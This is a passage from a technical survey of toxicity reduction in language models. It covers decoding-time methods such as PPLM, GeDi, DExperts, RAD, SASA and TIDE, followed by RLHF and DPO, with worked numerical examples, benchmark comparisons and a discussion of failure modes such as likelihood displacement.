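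Developers can strengthen the signal by raising it to a power. In this example, squaring it reduces the toxic share to 0.002 but raises the nonsense share to 0.08.

In practice, the hard part is estimating the signal for an unfinished text. "You are a" is harmless so far, and a classifier trained on complete comments may score such fragments badly. Methods differ largely in how they make this estimate and how much computation it takes.

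### Word lists

The simplest approach is to ban a list of words by setting their probabilities to zero and scaling up the rest. Gehman and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 with a public list of profanity and slurs. They also tried a softer version. It learns from labelled text how strongly each token is associated with toxicity and raises the logits of the non-toxic tokens.

Both versions treat a token the same way in every context, so neither can catch abuse written in ordinary words.

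### Steering with gradients

PPLM (Plug and Play Language Models) uses a classifier that takes the generator's hidden states as input. The network computes these numbers from the text so far and then turns them into logits. At each step, the software calculates the gradient, which gives the direction to change the hidden states to lower the classifier's toxicity score. It moves them slightly in that direction, recomputes the probabilities and draws a token. The model's weights stay the same, but the extra calculations make generation slow.

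Later gradient methods adjust the whole reply at once. They give each possible reply Y a score that combines fluency with a constraint such as low toxicity:

E(Y) = λ₁ log p(Y) + λ₂ f(Y)

Here f measures how well the reply meets the constraint, and the two λ values set the balance. Pynadath and Zhang (2025), in *Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing*, argue that earlier methods of this kind balance the two goals badly because they search among continuous numbers and make only small changes to the text. Their method works directly with tokens. It drafts a reply, uses the classifier's gradient to propose a better token for each position, and then rewrites the reply while penalising words far in meaning from the proposed ones. After several rounds, it returns the draft that best meets the constraint. They report that it decodes about twice as fast as earlier methods.

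### Guiding one model with another

FUDGE (2021) follows Bayes' rule most directly. A small classifier scores the unfinished text with each candidate token added, and FUDGE multiplies this score by the token's probability.

GeDi gets its signal from a language model that can write in either a toxic or a non-toxic style. If p₊ is the probability of the text so far in the non-toxic style and p₋ its probability in the toxic style, and both styles start with equal odds, then

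p(non-toxic | text) = p₊(text) / (p₊(text) + p₋(text))

A language model gives probabilities for the whole vocabulary at once, so GeDi can score every candidate token without running a classifier on each.

DExperts also uses two opposing models. As Ko, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Can Become Strong Self-Detoxifiers*, describe it, one is an "expert" that writes non-toxic text and the other an "anti-expert" that writes toxic text. The method combines them with the main model:

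q(x) ∝ p(x) × (p₊(x) / p₋(x))^α

In logits, this is softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻)). The method is similar to contrastive decoding, but it uses a polite model (the expert) and an abusive one (the anti-expert) instead of a strong and a weak one. If the expert gives an insult a probability of 0.05, the anti-expert gives it 0.60, and α = 1, the method divides the insult's weight by 12.

Xu and colleagues wanted to avoid the need for labelled toxic text. They had GPT-2 continue toxic prompts, collected about 130,000 of the resulting documents and trained a copy of GPT-2 on them. During generation, the original model picks the k most likely tokens and the toxic copy re-ranks them:

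q(x) ∝ 1 / p₋(x) for x among the top k, and 0 otherwise

The general formula also includes the original model's token scores, but the team gave these no weight to get the strongest effect. The original model therefore determines only which tokens make the shortlist.

For GPT-2 Large with k = 10, the mean toxicity score fell from 0.216 to 0.140 on story prompts and from 0.492 to 0.261 on toxic prompts. Raising k from 10 to 40 without the toxic copy had barely changed these scores. Reversing the re-ranking to favour the toxic copy's choices raised the score on toxic prompts to 0.580. The scores moved in both directions, which is good evidence that the signal caused the change.

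### Rewards

Reward-augmented decoding, or RAD, is Deng and Raffel's own method. A small reward model reads the text with each of the top k tokens added and returns a score ρ between 0 and 1, where a higher score means less toxic text. The new probabilities are

q = softmax(z + βρ)

This multiplies each token's weight by e^(βρ), so β controls how strongly the score ρ affects the weight. At β = 50, the multiplier for a token that scores 0.9 is about 148 times the multiplier for one that scores 0.8.

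The researchers trained the reward model, a version of GPT-2 Small, on 2 million comments with human toxicity ratings. They penalised its errors at every point in each comment, with later points counting more, so that it learned to score unfinished text. Like the generator, it reads text in one direction only, so the software can store and reuse earlier calculations. This reduces the number of tokens processed when scoring k candidates over m steps from on the order of k × m² to about k × m.

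Huang, Sengupta and colleagues (2025) introduced DeAL, a method that treats decoding as a search for the reply that best meets chosen goals. Users can supply their own rewards. The team tested simple rules, such as required keywords or a length limit, and broader goals, such as harmlessness and helpfulness.

### How much toxicity the early methods remove

Gehman and colleagues ran the first large comparison, using their own prompts and GPT-2 Small.

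| Method | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| Word filter | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Raised logits for non-toxic tokens | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| PPLM | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.49 |

The word filter did little to reduce toxicity, which suggests that much of it didn't depend on the listed words. PPLM had the lowest toxicity scores but took 14 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.2 seconds for GPT-2 alone. None of the methods was reliable on the hardest prompts. On 327 of them, every model tested, including the detoxified ones, produced at least one continuation with a toxicity score of 0.9 or higher.

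PPLM's lead is less certain than it looks in the table. Because the method was slow, the team sampled 10 continuations per prompt instead of 25 and used a tenth of the prompts. If 17% of prompts produce something toxic within 10 attempts, the share within 25 could be anywhere from 17% to 37%, depending on how unevenly the risk is spread across prompts. By the same reasoning, GPT-2 alone would produce something toxic within 10 attempts for at least 23% of prompts. PPLM therefore probably reduced toxicity, but it may not have beaten further training on non-toxic text.

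Xu and colleagues found a much weaker effect. On toxic prompts, PPLM lowered the mean score only from 0.492 to 0.460, and the text became far more repetitive, with diversity falling from 62 to 19 on the paper's scale. The two experiments differ in several ways:

| | Gehman and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Large |
| Prompts | 10,000, toxic and non-toxic | The 5,000 most toxic |
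| Length | Up to 20 tokens | Up to 200 tokens |
| Sampling | Nucleus, p = 0.9 | Top-k, k = 10 |
| Result reported | Worst of 10 continuations | Mean score |

Toxic prompts alone can't explain the gap, because PPLM also did well on Gehman and colleagues' toxic prompts. Deng and Raffel's comparison used GPT-2 Large, as Xu and colleagues did, but with short continuations and worst-case scoring, as in Gehman and colleagues' test. PPLM lowered the toxicity probability only from 0.257 to 0.240. This small drop makes length and scoring less likely explanations, and the model or the version of PPLM more likely ones. Deng and Raffel describe their version as using a word-based classifier, whereas Gehman and colleagues used the toxicity classifier that PPLM's developers had released.

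Deng and Raffel compared most of the methods described so far on 10,000 non-toxic prompts, with 25 continuations per prompt. They estimated fluency by the text's perplexity under the larger GPT-2 XL.

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large alone | 0.384 | 0.257 | 11.3 |
| PPLM | 0.376 | 0.240 | 32.6 |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 0.270 | 0.093 | 31.2 |
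| GeDi | 0.242 | 0.055 | 60.0 |
| DExperts | 0.201 | 0.021 | 32.4 |
| RAD, β = 50 | 0.183 | 0.014 | 13.1 |
| RAD, β = 300 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 20.0 |

At β = 50, RAD reduced the toxicity probability by 95% with a small rise in perplexity. GeDi and DExperts also removed most of the toxicity, but perplexity rose much more. Part of RAD's advantage in perplexity may come from the k = 20 setting used in the RAD rows, which limits the choice to the 20 most likely tokens and lowers perplexity by itself.

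These scores may also overstate how well RAD reduces toxicity. Its reward model was trained on ratings published by Jigsaw, which also runs Perspective API, the tool that scored the results. If the reward model and Perspective API miss the same kinds of toxicity, RAD could leave them in its output and the test would not detect them.

### Using the generator's own signals

Newer methods try to do without a separate reward model. SASA, which Ko and colleagues developed, relies on the fact that a language model's hidden states already carry information about toxicity. The researchers passed 2 million rated comments through the generator and recorded its hidden state at the end of each one. They then calculated the flat boundary that best separates the toxic comments from the rest. Its direction is

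w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂) / 2

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average hidden states for non-toxic and toxic comments, and Σ describes how the states vary around those averages. This takes one calculation and no training of the network.

During generation, SASA measures how far each candidate token would put the text from the boundary, and on which side. It then adds a bonus to the tokens on the non-toxic side. For example, after an angry message ending "I wish you", ordinary sampling gave "die" a probability of 0.03, and SASA reduced it to 0.003.

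The team tested SASA on the "challenging" prompts in Gehman and colleagues' dataset, which had drawn extremely toxic text from all the original models. With the base model Llama 2 7B, SASA lowered the toxicity probability from 0.974 to 0.447, while perplexity rose from 5.3 to 7.2. RAD lowered the toxicity probability to 0.499 with about the same perplexity. SASA worked better on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had already been aligned, lowering the toxicity probability from 0.892 to 0.171. Ko and colleagues suggest that alignment makes toxicity easier to detect in the hidden states.

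Adding a list of 403 banned words to SASA lowered Llama 2's expected maximum toxicity further, from 0.426 to 0.178. But perplexity rose from 7.2 to 19.7, so the text became much less natural.

DSCD, from Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DSCD*, compares predictions from different depths of the same network. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and software can read a next-token prediction from any of them. DSCD first finds the layer where safe and unsafe replies produce the most different hidden states, and treats it as the toxic layer. It takes the layer whose predictions differ most from the toxic layer's as the safe one, and the layer that differs most from the final layer as a source of false statements. It then combines their predictions:

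q_B = q_H − q_S + q_T

where H, S and T stand for the false-statement, safe and toxic layers. Each token's new score is the logarithm of its final-layer probability divided by q_B. Only tokens that pass a min-p cutoff of 0.1 are eligible.

The labels rest on the assumption that a layer that differs from the toxic one is safe, which isn't necessarily true. In tests, though, the combination cut the average probability of toxic tokens by 48.7%, while reversing the signs raised it by 11.2%.

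The main experiments measured how often models replied safely to adversarial requests, which is a broader goal than avoiding toxic language. On a version of Llama 2 7B without safety training, DSCD raised the average share of safe replies from 36% to 51%, while the model's score on the team's fluency measure fell slightly, from 6.85 to 6.37. Fine-tuning with DPO raised the share to 56%, and combining DPO with DSCD raised it to 61%. Supervised fine-tuning on safe replies raised it to 72% but lowered the fluency score to 4.29. On Qwen2 7B Instruct, DSCD raised the share from 42% to 58%, compared with 51% for DPO.

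Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDetox*, target attention heads, which carry information between positions in a text. They estimate how far each head's activity is both necessary and sufficient for toxicity. They then use the average difference in each head's activity between toxic sentences and polite paraphrases to shift the selected heads towards the polite side during generation. Strictly speaking, this changes the probabilities before the decoding rule uses them.

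The researchers tested the method on Llama 3 8B, Vicuna 7B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 7B. With Llama 3, the mean toxicity score from Detoxify, an open-source classifier, fell from 0.250 to 0.183 on one set of prompts and from 0.475 to 0.364 on another. Perplexity barely changed. Two people also rated 60 outputs from each version without knowing which was which. Their average toxicity rating fell from 0.240 to 0.184, a difference of only three or four outputs in 60.

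The same study shows why a low toxicity score isn't enough. Incoherent text can score well because it no longer contains anything offensive. Shifting 72 heads with double the usual strength lowered Llama 3's toxicity score to 0.011, but perplexity more than doubled, from 14.0 to 29.9, and the fluency rating fell from 1.28 to 0.45 on a three-point scale.

### Changing the prompt behind the scenes

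TIDE leaves the decoding rule alone and changes the numbers that represent the prompt. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, start from the prompt's embeddings, the list of numbers that stands for each token inside the model. Their software makes 8 or 16 slightly altered copies, generates a continuation from each and scores it for toxicity. From the differences in score, it estimates which way to move the embeddings:

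g = (1/N) Σ_i [(h(X + μU_i) − h(X)) / μ] × U_i

X is the original set of embeddings, U_i is a random change, μ is the size of the change, and h is the toxicity score of the resulting text. The software moves X a short distance against g and repeats the process until the score falls below 0.5. The changes are so small that the embeddings still correspond to the original words.

The table shows results on the challenging prompts, with three continuations per prompt at a temperature of 0.1. The last column uses Detoxify to compare TIDE with the RAD setting closest to it in perplexity.

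| Model | Expected maximum toxicity, before and after TIDE | Perplexity, before and after TIDE | Detoxify score, TIDE and RAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.572, 0.184 | 3.54, 5.21 | 0.123, 0.127 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.341, 0.144 | 4.28, 4.20 | 0.091, 0.237 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.547, 0.151 | 3.36, 4.57 | 0.112, 0.145 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.591, 0.156 | 4.13, 5.53 | 0.114, 0.121 |

TIDE clearly reduces toxicity, but the Perspective API figures overstate its lead over other methods. TIDE uses Perspective API to decide when to stop, so it optimises the same score that the main test reports. When Detoxify scores the results, TIDE is almost level with RAD on Llama and GPT-2. Its largest lead is on Qwen, where it is compared with RAD at a weak setting of β = 10.

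TIDE also generates a lot of text that users never see. With Llama, it needed about three rounds of 17 continuations per prompt, or roughly 50 drafts. A simpler method would be to generate that many drafts and return the least toxic one, but the team did not include this method in its comparison.

Saglam and Kalogerias also found that SASA had almost no effect on Llama's toxicity at a temperature of 0.1, even though they used the SASA developers' own code. They explain that a low temperature gives the top token nearly all the probability, so SASA's adjustment is too small to change the choice. Suppose an insult's logit is 1 higher than a polite word's. At T = 1, the insult is 2.7 times as likely, and a tenfold boost to the polite word makes it the more likely of the two. At T = 0.1, the insult is about 22,000 times as likely, and the same boost still leaves the insult about 2,200 times as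 likely if the software applies the boost after the temperature.

Even at a temperature of 1, SASA lowered Qwen3 4B's toxicity probability only from 0.637 to 0.595. It lowered GPT-2 Large's from 0.991 to 0.443, but RAD lowered it further, to 0.226. A method's results with one model and temperature are therefore a poor guide to its results with another.

### Why some researchers prefer this approach

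Decoding methods are attractive mainly because developers don't have to retrain the model. Further training is expensive for a large model, and Deng and Raffel point out that it can also make the model worse at text unlike its new training data. A decoding method leaves the weights unchanged, so a developer can strengthen the safeguard, weaken it or turn it off for a particular use. A children's tutoring service and a tool for researching hate speech could run the same model with different settings.

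Huang and colleagues argue that alignment during training depends on the model developer's idea of universal, fixed principles and can't incorporate several custom rewards, while decoding-time rewards let each user choose their own rules. A developer can in principle combine goals by multiplying several signals, such as the chance that a text is non-toxic and the chance that it stays on topic, but finding a good balance can be difficult. Pynadath and Zhang say that methods based on a weighted sum need exhaustive tuning and may still miss their targets.

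One reward model can also serve several generators, though it may work less well with those from a different model family. Deng and Raffel used the same small reward model with four sizes of LLaMA, up to 65 billion parameters. At β = 100, the largest model's toxicity probability fell from 0.215 to 0.081, while GPT-2 Large's fell to 0.005. They think the gap arises because LLaMA and the reward model split text into tokens differently, and they recommend using a reward model from the same family as the generator.

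Developers can combine this approach with alignment. SASA improved an aligned Llama model, and DSCD added to the effect of DPO. Huang and colleagues report that DeAL works well alongside RLHF. Ko and colleagues also show that, for a single token, SASA's formula is the exact solution to the kind of objective used in RLHF.

### What it costs

Speed depends on the method and the size of the generator. Deng and Raffel calculate that RAD multiplies the computing needed for GPT-2 Large by 3.4 but adds only 3% for LLaMA 65B, because the reward model is tiny by comparison. Deng and Raffel's figures imply about 26% more computing for a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, but Ko and colleagues, who did not use RAD's method of storing earlier calculations, measured 5.6 hours with RAD and 2.9 hours without it on Llama 2 7B. SASA took 3.1 hours on the same task. In Saglam and Kalogerias's tests on Llama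 3.1 8B, RAD averaged 1 second per prompt and TIDE averaged 9 seconds, although TIDE's median was 3.25 seconds.

These methods also need access to the model's workings. RAD, GeDi and DExperts need the next-token probabilities, SASA needs hidden states, and PPLM needs gradients. TIDE needs none of these, but it has to change the prompt's embeddings. A customer who can only send text to a commercial chatbot and read its replies can't use any of these methods, so the company that runs the model has to apply the safeguard.

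Every method is also limited by the signal it uses to identify toxic text. If a classifier misses politely worded contempt, the method will let it through, and if the classifier wrongly marks harmless mentions of minority groups as toxic, the method will suppress them. Stronger settings make these errors worse because they give more weight to small differences in the score.

The same tools can make text more toxic. Xu and colleagues showed this by reversing their re-ranking, and Saglam and Kalogerias note that reversing TIDE would do the same. They consider the risk small because the base models they studied already produce toxic text.

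The most serious limitation of the decoding methods described here is that they leave the weights unchanged, so anyone who downloads a model with public weights can run it with ordinary sampling and get the original behaviour back. They don't need to attack the safeguard or know how it works. A company that keeps its weights private can apply the safeguard to every request. A developer who releases them can only protect other people's copies by changing the weights before release.

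## What do preference-based fine-tuning and DPO add?

Preference-based fine-tuning changes the model's weights, and therefore the probabilities that every decoding method starts from. If training has made an insult improbable, plain sampling seldom produces it, and this protection remains when someone copies the weights to another computer. The size of the benefit depends on the preference comparisons used in training. In published experiments, the effect on toxicity ranges from no improvement to a drop of more than 90%.

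### Learning a reward from comparisons

The standard example of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI tuned to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three stages of building it.

They first hired about 40 contractors to write good replies, then trained GPT-3 on replies to about 13,000 prompts. This supervised stage uses the same penalty as ordinary training. The later stages start from the resulting model and use a frozen copy of it as the reference model.

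Next, the contractors ranked four to nine replies to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine replies gives 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. One reason to collect rankings is that people often find it easier to compare two replies than to write an expert one (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*).

The team then trained a second network, the reward model, on these pairs. It takes a prompt x and a reply y and returns a single number, r(x,y). The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, links rewards to choices:

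P(people prefer y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

Two replies with equal rewards each win half the time. A reply that is one point ahead wins 73% of the time, and one that is three points ahead wins 95%. For a pair in which people preferred y_w to y_l, the penalty during training is

L = −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l))

If a contractor preferred a polite reply to an insult, and the reward model scores the polite reply at 1 and the insult at 0, the penalty is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the penalty is 1.31. The penalty depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both doesn't change it.

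Toxicity doesn't appear in this formula either. It affects the reward only if the contractors ranked toxic replies lower.

In the last stage, the language model writes replies to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more probable. The objective is

maximise E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model, and β sets the penalty for moving away from the reference. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the earlier discussion of DAEMON. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to what it learned from, so a language model that drifts too far can earn high scores with bad replies. The penalty also preserves variety. Without it, the best strategy would be to give the single highest-scoring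 reply every time.

### The distribution that RLHF aims for

For a given reward and a given β, the objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) over all possible replies, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each reply's new probability is its original probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward.

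The proof takes two steps. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x,y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Putting this expression for r into the objective turns it into

β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence in the second term is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the best choice.

No computer can calculate Z(x) directly for a real model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible 20-token replies. RLHF therefore searches for π* by trial and error, and a trained model only approximates it.

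### A worked example with two replies

Suppose a prompt has only two possible replies. The reference model gives an insult a probability of 0.6 and a polite reply 0.4. The reward is 0 for the insult and 1 for the polite reply. At β = 0.5, the polite reply's weight is 0.4 × e² ≈ 2.96, while the insult's stays at 0.6. Dividing each weight by the sum of the two gives the new probabilities.

| Penalty β | Insult | Polite reply |
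|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 0.00007 | 0.99993 |

The best solution at β = 0.5 still includes an insult 17% of the time because removing the remaining insults would increase the penalty more than the reward. A model that always gave the polite reply would get the full reward of 1, minus a penalty of 0.46, for a total of 0.54. The solution in the table gets a reward of only 0.83, but its penalty is 0.20, so its total is 0.63. The original model's total is 0.40.

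The exponential factor is always positive, so any reply that the reference model can produce, including the insult, remains possible under π*. At β = 0.1, a service that drew a million replies to this prompt would still return the insult about 68 times.

Fine-tuning can also reverse the effect of a decoding setting. Suppose each reply is a single token and the temperature is lowered from 1 to 0.5. In the reference model, where the insult is the more probable reply, this raises its probability from 0.60 to 0.69. After tuning at β = 0.5, the insult is the less probable reply, and the same change lowers its probability from 0.17 to 0.04. Settings that favour probable text become safer once training has made insults improbable.

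### The same target as reward-guided decoding

The formula for π* closely resembles the ones for decoding-time detoxification. Reward-augmented decoding (RAD) multiplies each token's weight by e^(βρ), and RLHF's solution multiplies each reply's weight by e^(r/β). A larger β therefore strengthens the steering in RAD but keeps the model closer to the reference model in RLHF. RAD at β = 50 corresponds to RLHF at β = 0.02 if both use the same reward.

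The link to Bayes' rule is just as close. If a developer sets the reward to β log p(non-toxic | y), then exp(r/β) is simply p(non-toxic | y), and RLHF's solution becomes

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × p(non-toxic | y)

Deng and Raffel identify this rule as the basis of most re-weighting methods. A decoding method and a training run can therefore have the same target distribution.

They reach it differently, because decoding works one token at a time while the reward applies to the whole reply. The exact next-token rule is

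π*(t | s) ∝ π_ref(t | s) × (average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's ways of finishing s + t)

where s is the text so far and t is the candidate token. A harmless word loses weight if the reference model often follows it with abuse. Calculating that average would mean generating many endings for every candidate token, so RAD replaces it with a score for the unfinished text. Fine-tuning has its own approximation errors, from an imperfect reward model and incomplete training.

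In practice, preference-based fine-tuning and RAD differ in the resources they need and in who controls the safeguard. Ouyang and colleagues report that RLHF for the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with 3,640 to train GPT-3. (One petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a computer that performs 10^15 operations per second.) That is under 2% of the original computing, though it doesn't include the contractors' pay. The company does this training once, and each reply afterwards takes no more computing than before, whereas RAD adds computing to every reply.

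Training also fixes β in advance, so a developer can't vary the safeguard's strength from one request to the next, as they could with a decoding method. But the safeguard is built into the weights, so copies of the model include it, although later training can weaken it.

### From the formula to DPO

RLHF needs a reward model, a language model that generates text throughout training, and a reinforcement learning algorithm that can be unstable. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to avoid all three. They start from the rearranged formula above, which expresses the reward in terms of the probabilities of the tuned and reference models.

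The difficulty is Z(x), which nobody can calculate. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both replies answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), and it cancels. Replacing π* with the model in training, π, gives the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO):

L_DPO = −log σ( β log [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

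The first ratio measures how much more probable the preferred reply has become since training began, and the second measures this for the rejected reply. The loss falls when the first ratio grows relative to the second. Dividing by π_ref makes the loss depend on how much each reply's probability has changed, not on how probable it was at the start. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that this division also brings in the KL penalty, so the loss needs no separate term for it. A larger β gives more weight to a given change in the ratios, so the model can fit the comparisons with a smaller departure from the reference.

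Each training step raises the log probability of the preferred reply and lowers that of the rejected one. The size of the step depends on the weight

σ( β log [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] − β log [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] )

which is large when the model still orders the two replies wrongly and small once it orders them correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weight could make the model's text degenerate.

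In the two-reply example, training begins with π equal to π_ref, so both ratios are 1, the loss is 0.69 and the weight is 0.5. With β = 0.5, when the insult's probability has fallen to 0.17, the loss on a pair that favours the polite reply is 0.31 and the weight is 0.27. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that people will choose the polite reply in 73% of comparisons if its reward is one point higher. If they do, the upward and downward steps balance at this point, and training settles at the same 0.17 as RLHF.

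If everyone chooses the polite reply, there is no such balance. The loss keeps falling as the insult's probability approaches zero, and the reference model no longer limits the change. Developers then rely on stopping training in time.

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than RLHF with PPO, the usual algorithm, and its summaries and single-turn dialogue were as good or better.

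### InstructGPT became less toxic only on request

Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on prompts from Gehman and colleagues' dataset, choosing them evenly across the toxicity scale. They scored the output with Perspective API and also had people rate it for 1,729 prompts. Because the sample contained more toxic prompts than usual, the comparisons between models matter more than the absolute scores.

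| Instruction before the prompt | InstructGPT compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|
| Be safe and respectful | About 25% fewer toxic outputs |
| None | No clear difference |
| Produce toxic text | Much more toxic |

The human ratings agreed with Perspective API on the first two results. The most likely explanation is that the contractors were instructed to put helpfulness to the user ahead of harmlessness during training, and the reward model learned that priority. InstructGPT became better at following prompts, including requests for abuse.

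The supervised model from the first stage was the least toxic in this test, but people also liked its text least and found it least connected to the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues suspect it may have written very short or degenerate continuations. Comparisons that reward relevance and completeness can therefore work against low toxicity. Across the wider range of customer prompts, people preferred the largest InstructGPT model's output to GPT-3's 85% of the time, so RLHF clearly made the changes it was meant to make, though toxicity was a minor part of them.

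### When the comparisons are about toxicity

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) presented both base models and versions tuned for chat, which let other researchers compare a model before and after alignment. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (Li, Yong and Bach, 2024) cites one such comparison, in which Llama 2 versions tuned on preferences were less toxic in several languages. But those versions learned from large, mixed collections of preferences, so it is hard to tell which preferences reduced the toxicity.

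Li and colleagues therefore ran a cleaner experiment. They used DPO to train six base models, including Llama 2, on 24,576 English examples. Each example had a prompt, a toxic continuation and a preferred non-toxic one. They then gave the models toxic prompts in 17 languages and sampled 25 continuations of 20 tokens for each prompt. The table gives averages across the languages.

| Model | Toxicity probability, before and after DPO | Expected maximum toxicity, before and after DPO | Perplexity, before and after DPO |
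|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 46.8%, 3.9% | 0.502, 0.157 | 18.7, 23.7 |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 45.6%, 6.3% | 0.493, 0.185 | 18.6, 25.4 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2%, 14.5% | 0.517, 0.269 | 19.1, 21.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.5%, 21.4% | 0.557, 0.314 | 14.3, 17.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.2%, 20.1% | 0.613, 0.298 | 16.3, 19.9 |
| Aya-23 8B | 56.8%, 23.2% | 0.559, 0.303 | 15.8, 18.3 |

The models used the same decoding method before and after fine-tuning, nucleus sampling at p = 0.8 with a temperature of 0.9, so the improvement came from the change in their probabilities. Even with these fairly conservative settings, the base models produced at least one toxic continuation for about half of the prompts.

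More surprisingly, training on English examples also reduced toxicity in languages such as Arabic, Chinese, Korean and Russian. Earlier studies had found that training a model to refuse malicious instructions in English carried over poorly to other languages. Li and colleagues trace the transfer of detoxification to neurons that respond to toxic text in many languages. For mGPT, toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean and Czech, possibly because the model represents these languages less similarly to English.

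The larger models improved less, but their size may not be the cause. The team updated all the weights of the two smallest models but trained less than 2% of the parameters in the larger ones, and it thinks this difference is the likely explanation.

DPO had side effects similar to those of decoding-time methods. Perplexity rose for every model, and a higher learning rate reduced toxicity further but raised perplexity more. Most of the larger models also produced less varied text. In Aya-23's output, for example, the proportion of distinct two-word sequences dropped from 0.78 to 0.66. DPO seems to have had little effect on general ability. BLOOM 7.1B's scores on three standard tests, in four languages, changed by less than one percentage point.

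The contrast with InstructGPT is large, and a likely reason is the content of the comparisons. Li and colleagues' examples all marked the non-toxic text as better, while InstructGPT's comparisons covered everything that customers asked for. The studies also used different models, prompts and training methods, so comparing them can't show how much each factor contributed.

### Flawed comparisons

Fine-tuning reproduces the judgements in its data, including the bad ones. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and most comparisons were judged by only one contractor to save money. The contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this group doesn't represent everyone the model affects. They suggest giving more weight to judgements from members of a minority group when the text is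 about that group.

The two-reply example shows how errors in the preference data affect the model's output even when the optimisation works as intended. Suppose everyone agrees that the polite reply is better, but 10% of the recorded choices are mistakes. The reward model then learns a reward difference of log(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2, and at β = 0.5 the insult's probability falls from 0.60 to 0.018. If 30% of the choices are mistakes, the difference shrinks to 0.85, and the probability falls only to 0.22. If 60% of the choices favour the insult, perhaps because the annotators found it funny, its probability rises to 0.77.

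A reward model also has to judge text from people and situations outside its data. Ouyang and colleagues divided their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the fifth group's choices correctly 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. The drop is small, but all five groups came from the same pool of contractors.

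### How DPO can lower the preferred reply too

DPO can fail even when every comparison in its training data is correct. Its loss depends on how much the preferred reply's probability has risen relative to the rejected one's, so the loss can fall while both replies become less probable. The lost probability goes to other replies, which may be worse than either. Razin, Malladi and colleagues call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024).

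Suppose a prompt invites abuse, and a model gives one polite refusal a probability of 0.50, a second polite refusal 0.40 and an insult 0.10. People compare only the two refusals and slightly prefer the first. If DPO training at β = 0.1 moves the probabilities to 0.20, 0.01 and 0.79, the first refusal falls to 40% of its original probability and the second to 2.5%. Because the second falls proportionally further, the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.56, even though the insult is now by far the most probable reply. The training data didn't penalize the insult because no comparison included it.

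Razin and colleagues showed that this can happen even with one prompt and replies of a single token. When they trained the small model OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and the probability of "Yes" rose. Training Llama 3 8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" lowered the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39 and raised the probability of tokens such as "No" and "Never".

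The cause is how the network represents similar words. It stores a vector, a list of numbers, for each token in the vocabulary, and a token's logit is higher the better its vector matches the current hidden state. DPO pushes the hidden state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. The vectors for "No" and "Never" have much in common, and the subtraction cancels whatever they share. The remaining direction may have little to do with refusing or denying, and it can match the vector for "Yes" better than the one for "No".

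For longer replies, the team derived a similarity score from the hidden states:

CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − H⁺ · H⁺

H⁺ is the sum of the hidden states along the preferred reply, H⁻ is the same sum for the rejected reply, and the dot is the inner product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. A high score means the network represents the two replies as similar. When Razin and colleagues trained models on groups of 512 examples from a common preference dataset, training on groups with higher scores consistently lowered the probability of the preferred replies more. The number of edits needed to turn one reply into the other did not predict this effect.

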